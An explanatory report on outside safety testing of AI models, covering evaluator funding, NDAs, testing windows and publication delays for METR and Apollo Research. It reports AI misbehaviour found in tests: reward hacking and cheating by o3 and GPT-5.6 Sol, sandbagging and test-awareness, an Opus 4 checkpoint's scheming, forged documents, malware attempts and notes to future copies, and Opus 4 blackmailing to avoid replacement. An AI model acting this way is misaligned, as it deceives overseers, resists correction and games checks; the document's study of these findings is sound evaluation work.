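# Outside Safety Reports on New AI Models: Who Publishes Them, When, and What the Press and Public Can Learn

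## Who tests a new AI model, and how the findings reach the public

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a long document the same day describing the model's abilities and dangers. Some of the evidence in it comes from third-party evaluators, which are organisations that had no part in building the model. They ask the model questions, set it tasks and look for ways it misbehaves. If the developer lets an evaluator test the model before the public can use it, the evaluator has pre-deployment access.

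Only a few dozen outside organisations worldwide test AI models for safety, according to one nonprofit head interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR reported that, as of September 2026, no law required a company to give any of them access. The developer therefore decides whether to invite an evaluator, and it often has a say in what the evaluator may publish.

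### Four kinds of document

Most readers learn about the findings from the system card, which some developers call a model card. The developer writes the card and releases it with the model. It describes what the model can do, what risks it poses and how the safety tests went. NPR noted that details of how the testers reached those results can be scant.

Many system cards have a section on outside testing. This section may contain the evaluator's own words or the developer's summary of the findings. In both cases, the developer publishes it in its own document and chooses the date.

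Some evaluators also publish separate reports on their own websites, as METR, an American research nonprofit, has done for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other models. These reports can be longer than a section in a system card and can come out on a different day.

In a risk report, a developer describes the dangers its models pose and argues that it has them under control. Developers publish these reports periodically, not necessarily when they release a model. An outside reviewer may then publish an assessment of the argument. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the automation of research, and METR posted its review of that section on May 8. In the months between, the public could read Anthropic's reasoning but not METR's assessment of it.

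### The evaluators and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, could escape their developers' control. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022 inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

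Donors pay for most of this work. METR names the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and many others as donors, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that it raised 71 million dollars in six months. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept significant free use of their models, and according to NPR, METR itself has disclosed that this and its access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal ties to company employees. Several donors belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators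 for such ties.

Apollo Research, a British evaluator, specialises in scheming, in which a model pursues an aim while hiding it from the people in charge. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that even companies that take safety seriously could be tempted to put speed first. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests how much a model knows and can do in biology, where the fear is that it could help with weapons. It is harder to establish who pays these two. The sector as a whole has not settled who pays for testing, and a computer scientist interviewed in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) called money the underlying problem.

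Taxpayers fund the two government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests whether models can help with weapons and hacking, influence people and act alone, and how strong their safeguards are. METR lists AISI as a funder, so British public money supports two of the five evaluators described here. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also began as an AI Safety Institute. Testing with it was voluntary at first. In February 2025, Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced a partnership that let developers have Scale AI, a data company, run the tests and then choose whether to show the government the results. Both countries belong to a ten-member international network that works on common methods. NAAIMES (2026), the network's guide to best practice, calls third-party evaluators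 crucial to trust in advanced AI.

### From the agreement to publication

Outside testing begins with a contract. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers that make up that industry body, says an assessor should have confidentiality agreements and secure systems in place before it sees anything, and should then receive only the minimum information it needs. The contract usually contains or amounts to a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what the assessor may publish about what it was shown. Negotiating these terms can reduce the time left for testing, and their wording can determine, before testing starts, whether an unwelcome result will be published. Formal terms are fairly new. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces an earlier statement in which METR described its early work for Anthropic and OpenAI as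 informal pilots.

METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that the organisation gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that project see what the model writes. Staff may not use non-public knowledge when commenting on a company. They also learn not to say that they lack access to a model, since a denial would reveal information too. So when an evaluator is silent about a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it wasn't invited to test it, is still testing it or isn't allowed to discuss it.

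Confidentiality rules also apply to the developer's employees. CNBC reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed that account.

Next the evaluator gets access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the checkpoint may differ from what the public gets. Evaluators may also want a version that the public won't get. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the AI Security Institute asked for both the version meant for release and a copy without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. The institute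 was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the final one and are available earlier, but it admitted that nobody had worked out how close the resemblance needs to be. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for weeks or months, can also get access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI's pilot of this looks more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

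Outside evaluators are short of time for testing. A policy head at the research group Palisade told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra and cut down its plans to fit, but got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

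A shorter window limits which tests can be run. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including time for staff to check the results and write them up. Closer work, in which people devise new attacks and read individual successes and failures, takes one to two weeks. The deepest tier, which uses full teams of experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers, can take several weeks. By these estimates, four business days are enough for automated tests and little else, and the institute warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. To save time, it designs its experiments and drafts its report before the model arrives.

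Computing power matters in the same way. When the institute let a model use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million on simulated hacking tasks, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A model may therefore score low mainly because the testers had too little time or computing power.

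Access to more than the model's answers can also change a finding. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo its models' reasoning traces, the records of their intermediate reasoning. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead its developer to block it. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring, but OpenAI reported that in 52 per cent of those samples the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test, compared with none in the comparison condition. Without the traces, Apollo could have reported only the correct answers.

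The evaluator then sends preliminary results to the developer, ideally before release, partly so that the company can fix the problems and the evaluator can test again. The developer may also spot a mistake in the evaluation, such as a task that no model could have solved because a file was missing. Fixes and corrections are both good reasons for findings to change, but they leave readers unsure whether a published weakness still exists in the product, or whether a published score was the first one.

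After that, the developer reviews the draft and may ask for redactions, the removal of information before publication. METR's Frontier Risk Report studied what AI agents could do inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence the public report could include. Each round of approval takes time, and the slowest of the four companies can delay the rest.

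Publication comes last. The system card has to be ready on release day. An evaluator's own report has no such deadline, and the evaluator may still be checking results, waiting for approval or starting on the next model. Staff are also scarce. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard.

### Why developers review drafts, and why critics worry

Developers have two serious reasons to read a draft before it is published. First, an evaluator with early access learns trade secrets, and a careless sentence could reveal details of an unreleased product to a competitor. Second, a report that explains exactly how a tester got round a safeguard also shows other people how to do it. The AI Security Institute treats such details as extremely sensitive, even though it has no product to protect. Evaluators also withhold information from developers. The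 institute wants companies to know enough about its tests to trust the results, but not to learn the full method.

Companies also have a bad reason to want material cut. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a study of how evaluators write up their work, argues that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence what gets reported, and that even a rigorous test can mislead if the report on it is selective. Outside readers can't tell whether a paragraph was cut because it would help an attacker or because it would embarrass the company. An evaluator could refuse the cut, but it needs the company to give it access to the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

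None of this shows that a developer has suppressed any particular finding. Readers could judge better if they were told plainly whether the developer could only comment on the draft, could remove confidential details, or could stop the report altogether. The word "review" can cover all three of these very different powers.

### Four questions for every case

Such statements have been rare. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside groups. Nearly all described what the testers examined and how, but only 7 stated the resources used, such as the level of access, computing power and time. Only 3 gave any account of how the testers were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those mostly dealt with the people hired to provide human comparison scores.

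Guidance has improved since. AEF-1 includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. OpenAI recommends that reports specify the tested system, its safeguards and the budget, including elapsed time, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Its list doesn't include who approved the text.

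Four questions cover most of what a reader needs, and they apply equally to a company, a nonprofit and a government institute:

1. Which version of the model did the evaluator test? A result from an early checkpoint, or from a copy without safeguards, may not hold for the product on sale.
2. For how long? Four days without a worrying result is weaker evidence than four weeks without one. A worrying result needs less time to count, because one confirmed example can be enough.
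3. Who could block publication? The answer lies in the contract, which is seldom public, so it often depends on what the evaluator chooses or is free to disclose.
4. When did the public learn of the finding? The date to compare is the day of release, when people start to use the model and most of the news coverage appears.

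## METR's reports on OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists and dates the evaluation reports the organisation has published since 2023. Nine of them cover OpenAI models that METR tested with the company's cooperation, and five cover Anthropic models (two reports cover both). METR published its reports on o3 and GPT-5 on the day OpenAI released each model, and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on the day the company began a limited preview. In the 14 months from o3 to Sol, METR got to see much more of what it was testing, but OpenAI still had to approve the Sol report before METR could publish it.

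### o3, April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on April 16, 2025. METR had tested earlier checkpoints of both. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, reports that METR described the work as taking "only three weeks". OpenAI wrote in the system card that it took 15 days. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

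METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half and o4-mini's at an hour and a quarter. Both models were more capable than any other public model and exceeded METR's projection from the earlier trend. METR also found that o3 sometimes engaged in reward hacking, getting a good score by tampering with the test instead of doing the task. It did this in about 1 per cent of attempts overall, but far more often on some tasks. When METR asked it to make a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring instead in 5 of 24 runs. METR scored successful hacks as zero, a rule that mattered much more in its later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

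METR saw no sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in o3's output. But OpenAI conceded in its summary that sandbagging might not be visible in the output, and that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* quoted METR's warning that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. METR expected that more effort would produce higher scores, so the hour and a half o3 managed in this test is probably not the most it could do. METR also thought that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risk.

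On April 11, five days before the release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its own staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted that the story cited eight people familiar with the matter. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, and one person told the Financial Times that dangerous capabilities were found only two months into that testing. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quoted another source, who knew the work on o3: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important".

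The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised two complaints from the same story besides length. A former technical employee said that testing checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI had also promised to test for misuse with versions of its models fine-tuned (given extra training) on dangerous subjects, but had reportedly done so only for older, less capable models.

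OpenAI replied that it had automated some of the tests and so needed less time for them. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

Automation is a fair answer for tests that a computer can both run and mark. It's a weaker answer to the GPT-4 example if people spent the two months trying things that nobody had thought to put in a test. The Financial Times's sources were anonymous, though, and outsiders can't tell which groups had days and which had weeks.

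METR's own access had grown to three weeks with o3. According to miclchen, it had o1-preview for 6 days in September 2024 and GPT-4.5 for 7 days in February 2025. The longer periods in earlier years went to other people. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, and those who probed GPT-4o had about two and a half months before launch. Both accounts can therefore be true, since some testers lost months even though METR gained two weeks.

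### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025. METR sent back preliminary results on August 1, and published its report on August 7, the day OpenAI released the model. METR therefore had three weeks for testing, which left six days for OpenAI to react to the results and review the report, and for METR to finish writing it.

METR had about as much time as it had for o3, but much better information. OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning traces in some of the tests and answered what METR called an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about facts that no outside test could establish. OpenAI answered no when asked, for example, whether it had trained the model in a way that would teach it to hide its reasoning, whether it knew of techniques that would make the model drastically more capable, and whether anyone at the company had seen evidence against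 METR's results.

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that the increased access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said the checklist had made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. That confidence depends on OpenAI telling the truth, because the checklist doesn't give METR the means to check the company's claims. It does put those claims on record, which makes a false one riskier for the company.

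METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. It expected the same to hold for a better model if the improvement over GPT-5 was no larger than GPT-5's improvement over o3.

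The reasoning traces helped support the conclusion about deception. METR used another model, o4-mini, to check the traces from 789 runs, and the check found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff then read some of the traces themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly named the task and identified METR as the task's maker, but it guessed wrong in others. METR thought a sufficiently capable model could fool tests like these, though it considered GPT-5 very unlikely to be that capable.

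METR also pointed out a timing problem that more access would not have solved. Two of the dangers it was looking for, theft of the model and misuse or misbehaviour inside the company, begin before any customer can use the model. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act on it would have passed by July 10. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded that outside groups finished testing GPT-5 after OpenAI had deployed it widely among its own staff.

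Like the later report on Sol, the GPT-5 report carried a note on independence. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, gave more detail in comments on the forum LessWrong. Sato listed three redactions:

- further details and some specific wording of the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about the interim report that METR sent OpenAI on August 1

He said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that it was reasonable for OpenAI to review this kind of report.

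Even this much disclosure is unusual, and each cut has an ordinary commercial reason. OpenAI's answers could describe its training methods, and long reasoning extracts could help a competitor copy the model. But the redacted passages are the ones a sceptical reader would most want. The checklist and the traces are the evidence for METR's claim that GPT-5 wasn't hiding its abilities, and the material about August 1 might show what OpenAI knew about the results six days before release. Readers have to trust Sato that nothing in these passages would change their conclusions. He had seen the material and volunteered the list, which is some reason to trust him.

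Three months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. OpenAI said it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract wording goes further, allowing testers to publish research only with OpenAI's prior written approval. Testers must also keep confidential the output of any model that isn't yet public and any work they created by using one.

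The definition of a non-public model covers "versions and snapshots" that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the tester wants to publish. Read literally, the definition could keep results from an early checkpoint confidential even after the finished model goes on sale, because the public never gets that checkpoint. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so METR's terms may differ.

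According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators can publish without OpenAI's approval if they wait until a model is released and test the public version independently. For work done before release, OpenAI reviews the text and may redact it. It also has the final say over what its system cards include about that work.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026 as a limited preview and released it to the public on July 9. METR's report came out with the preview, so the public could read it 13 days before most people could use the model.

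This time OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, so there is no doubt that METR tested the model OpenAI sells. METR also got the raw reasoning traces, updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's safety practices, and a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR didn't state how many days it had to test the model.

METR had good access, but its main measurement, the time horizon, failed. To estimate it, METR gives a model software tasks that would take a skilled person from a few minutes to many hours and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve of success rate against task length, which normally falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This works only if the marks reflect whether the model did the task.

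METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task had ruled out. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's overall result depended almost entirely on how it chose to score such attempts.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
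|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Assuming a 40-hour week, Sol could do tasks that take a person a day and a half, nearly two weeks, or almost seven weeks, depending on how METR counts the attempts in which Sol cheated. Each method has a fault. Counting every cheat as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper end of the middle estimate is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

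METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. A reader who wants a single figure could reasonably use 11.3 hours, because METR applied the same rule to earlier models. But the rule was designed for models that cheated less, and a trend line that ends with this figure partly reflects how Sol behaves in tests.

The amount of cheating also depends on the test. METR noted that the evaluation's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), found that Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of samples in its hacking tests, compared with 15 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. So METR's finding doesn't mean that Sol cheats more than older models on every test.

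METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and that its capacity for self-improvement fell short of "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's own safety framework. Because the time horizon measurement couldn't support this judgment, METR used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and relied more heavily on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model concealed misbehaviour, and METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is plausible for a model that misbehaves as openly as Sol did, but it can't show that OpenAI catches everything.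 METR acknowledged that testing before release could never settle that question, which would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

The report opened with the note on independence. METR had worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with the company that the review would look for confidential information and would not approve or reject conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other change it considered a problem. It was free to publish any part that depended only on information that had since become public.

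But OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, or as accountability they could rely on METR to provide. It also called the evaluation an excellent step forward, and argued that evaluators could work out methods more easily without the added friction of a formal oversight role.

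The judgement that Sol couldn't automate AI research relied partly on scores that OpenAI had shared privately, so OpenAI may have been able to block it. There's no sign that OpenAI tried to block anything. But the conclusion was favourable to the company, so it is a poor test of whether the informal understanding would hold if METR decided that a model was too dangerous to release.

OpenAI's treatment of the report in its system card is a better guide, because some of METR's findings were unflattering. OpenAI linked to the full text and reported that the cheating rate was unusually high and that METR didn't consider the time horizon robust. OpenAI also suggested that the cheating might come from training the model to follow instructions better and to be more persistent. The summary is accurate, but it left out all three figures and the note on independence, so someone who read only the card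 would not learn how far apart the estimates were or that OpenAI had approved METR's post.

### How long readers waited for each report

The table shows how quickly METR's findings have reached the public. It covers every report that METR marks on its list as a partnership with the developer. The gap is the number of days from the model's release to METR's report.

| Model | Release | METR's report | Gap in days |
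|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | March 14, 2023 | March 17, 2023 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 7, 2024 | 86 |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | June 20, 2024 | October 30, 2024 | 132 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | 101 |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | 57 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | 0 |
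| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | April 4, 2025 | 39 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 (limited preview) | June 26, 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | September 22, 2026 | 0 |

Until April 2025, the gap between a model's release and METR's report varied widely for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Since o3, all five reports have come out on release day. Four of them cover OpenAI models, so there is only one recent case for Anthropic.

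The older delays could make a report nearly useless to someone choosing a model. METR published its findings on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight days after Anthropic released an upgraded version, and its report on GPT-4o almost three months after that model's release. With same-day publication, journalists can compare the evaluator's own account with the developer's summary while they write about the launch. For Sol, they could learn about the cheating and the approval clause nearly two weeks before OpenAI published its system card.

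METR has to meet a deadline that the developer sets. It had o1-preview for six days and published on time, but reported that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. It had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks, and 15 days passed between the first checkpoint and the report. Among other evaluators, SecureBio had eight days for its work on GPT-5.5, according to miclchen, and the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If a test goes wrong near the end, the evaluator can publish the problem or miss the deadline. When the time-horizon measurement went wrong for Sol, METR published the problem, and by late September 2026 its list had no second report on Sol that resolved it.

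A row of zeros also doesn't cover models that never got a report. METR's list has no partnership report on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, all of which OpenAI released between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol. Because of METR's confidentiality rules, outsiders can't easily find out why.

Same-day publication also makes the developer's approval harder to avoid. To have a report ready for release day, an evaluator must test the model while it is still secret, which it can only do under an NDA. By contrast, METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 after anyone could download them, with no involvement from their Chinese developer, and no developer had to approve what it wrote. Those reports came out about six to seven weeks after the models did.

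## Apollo Research's findings on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

Unlike METR's reports, Apollo Research's findings on Claude Opus 4 first appeared in the developer's own system card, which Anthropic released with the model on May 22, 2025. Anthropic quoted Apollo's summary, including its advice not to deploy the version Apollo had tested.

### What Apollo found and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic wrote in the card that it contracted with Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. In describing the work, Anthropic didn't say how many days Apollo had or whether it paid Apollo. Apollo tested an early checkpoint to see whether the model could deceive and sabotage the people running it, and how readily it would do so. In most of the tests, Apollo used a system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts) to tell the model to pursue some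 goal "at any cost".

Under these conditions, the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it forged legal documents, tried to write self-spreading malware or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also underperform on purpose when it found that a high score would lead its developer to withdraw it.

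Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the checkpoint wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The checkpoint was worse than two older Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. But Apollo wrote that where deception was useful, it "schemes and deceives at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model", either publicly or within the company.

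Anthropic replied directly below that it had seen much the same behaviour itself, and it called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning. It attributed most of the problem to the checkpoint's willingness to obey harmful system prompts. While investigating this, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes, because it didn't think the omission was the sole cause.

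Anthropic also had doubts about the tests. Some used obviously made-up details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. These are fair reasons not to treat Apollo's results as a forecast of everyday behaviour, but they don't explain why this checkpoint did so much worse than earlier models had on Apollo's tests.

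Apollo did not retest the model before release, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had no results from the same tests on the final Opus 4. Anthropic believed that the model's behaviour was "now roughly in line with other deployed models", partly because of similar scenarios in its own automated audit. On release day, the public therefore had an outside finding only about an unreleased version and had to rely on Anthropic's word that the released one was better.

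Anthropic may not have been able to run Apollo's tests itself. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) said that Apollo hadn't shared the full details of its evaluations. Apollo had sent a private report, which Anthropic later passed to METR with some more details. Withholding details keeps a developer from training a model to pass the test, but here it probably meant that only Apollo could tell whether the fix had worked.

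According to the same report, Anthropic used a few dozen prompts during training that were made with the same tools as the automated audit, which could have improved the model's audit results. Anthropic argued that this was far too little to matter, because it had seen no appreciable change in the model's behaviour even in the narrow areas those prompts covered, and the audit generates new scenarios each time it runs. The argument is plausible for a few dozen prompts, but only Anthropic has the data to test it.

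Apollo published its retest in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) on June 19, four weeks after the release. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo compared the early checkpoint with the released model and found that the released model schemed significantly less. This supports Anthropic's claim that its changes worked. It is weaker support for the claim that Opus 4 was now in line with other models, because an unusually high rate can fall a lot and still be high.

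A reader who relied on the card could easily miss the retest. The revised edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) opens with a list of corrections from July and September 2025, and none mentions Apollo.

Anthropic still deserves credit for printing the advice. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had both been criticized for late or missing cards. The Future of Life Institute counted 122 pages in Anthropic's card, against 31.5 in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini and 17 in Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But outside evaluations took up only about 2 of Anthropic's pages and 5 of OpenAI's.

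A cynic could say this admission was easy to make, because it concerned a version that Anthropic never sold, and Anthropic could announce the problem and the repair on the same page. That objection is weaker for the card's other notorious finding, which apparently applied to the released model.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic ran the blackmail test itself. It asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, Anthropic told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

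Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails stated that the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also used blackmail in a noticeable fraction of runs, but less often.

Anthropic built the scenario to produce blackmail. When Opus 4 had other ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them. Anthropic removed those options, so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". Anthropic's system card describes such extreme actions by the final model as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

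These statements are compatible. In one scenario, 84 per cent of runs ended in blackmail, but that figure doesn't measure how often a customer would meet such a situation. The test does show what the model would do when it had both the incentives and the opportunity, at least in a fictional scenario. Anthropic attributed the result to "Claude Opus 4" without mentioning an early checkpoint, and it notes in the card's introduction that results come from the deployed model unless otherwise specified.

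### How the press reported the two findings

Most of the early headlines presented the test as a real event. Fortune headlined Nolan's (2025) story "Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down". Entrepreneur went further, headlining Shibu's (2025) story "New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down".

Both articles appeared on May 23, the day after the release. Neither headline mentions a test, but both articles do so near the top. Nolan's summary has the words "in a fictional test", and Shibu's refers to "a test scenario". Shibu's subheading also conveys that the choice was between blackmail and deactivation. The "You" in the headline is a problem because it applies a rate from one constructed scenario to the reader. The card, by contrast, calls such behavior "rare and difficult to elicit".

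Other outlets followed the same pattern. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* called the events "fabricated" in its subheading and described the fictional company in the text. TechCrunch's story, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's New AI Model Turns To Blackmail*, opened by saying the model frequently tried to blackmail developers and described the fictional company in the next sentence. The headline and opening lines of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) don't mention that the shutdown was invented. By June 23, Fortune (2025) was calling the test "a highly engineered experiment" and explaining that it left the model only two real options.

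Journalists reported Apollo's finding more carefully. TechCrunch included the key qualification in its headline, *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 AI model*. Nolan's summary also referred to early versions, and the Fortune article specified that Apollo had advised against deploying one. Live Science's article on Apollo's June study, *The more advanced AI models get, the better they are at deceiving*, kept the qualification too. Only TechCrunch's term "safety institute" might confuse readers, since it could make Apollo, a private evaluator, sound like one of the government institutes.

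The wording of the card may explain part of the difference. Nearly every point in Apollo's summary, as Anthropic printed it, includes the phrase "[the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot]", so a journalist who quoted it would have had to remove the qualification on purpose. The 84 per cent figure appears in its own sentence, a paragraph before the explanation that the model had no other way to survive, so a journalist could more easily quote it without that condition.

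The blackmail test soon overshadowed Apollo's finding. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison wrote that the test had "unsurprisingly" attracted a lot of media attention. He added that Anthropic then tested 16 models and reported that the problem wasn't unique to its own.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to a paragraph in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, Apollo found no instances of egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested.

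That made the model's good behaviour hard to interpret, because the suspicion may have caused it. Apollo believed it would need substantial further experiments to learn much and expected them to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. According to the same paragraph, the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

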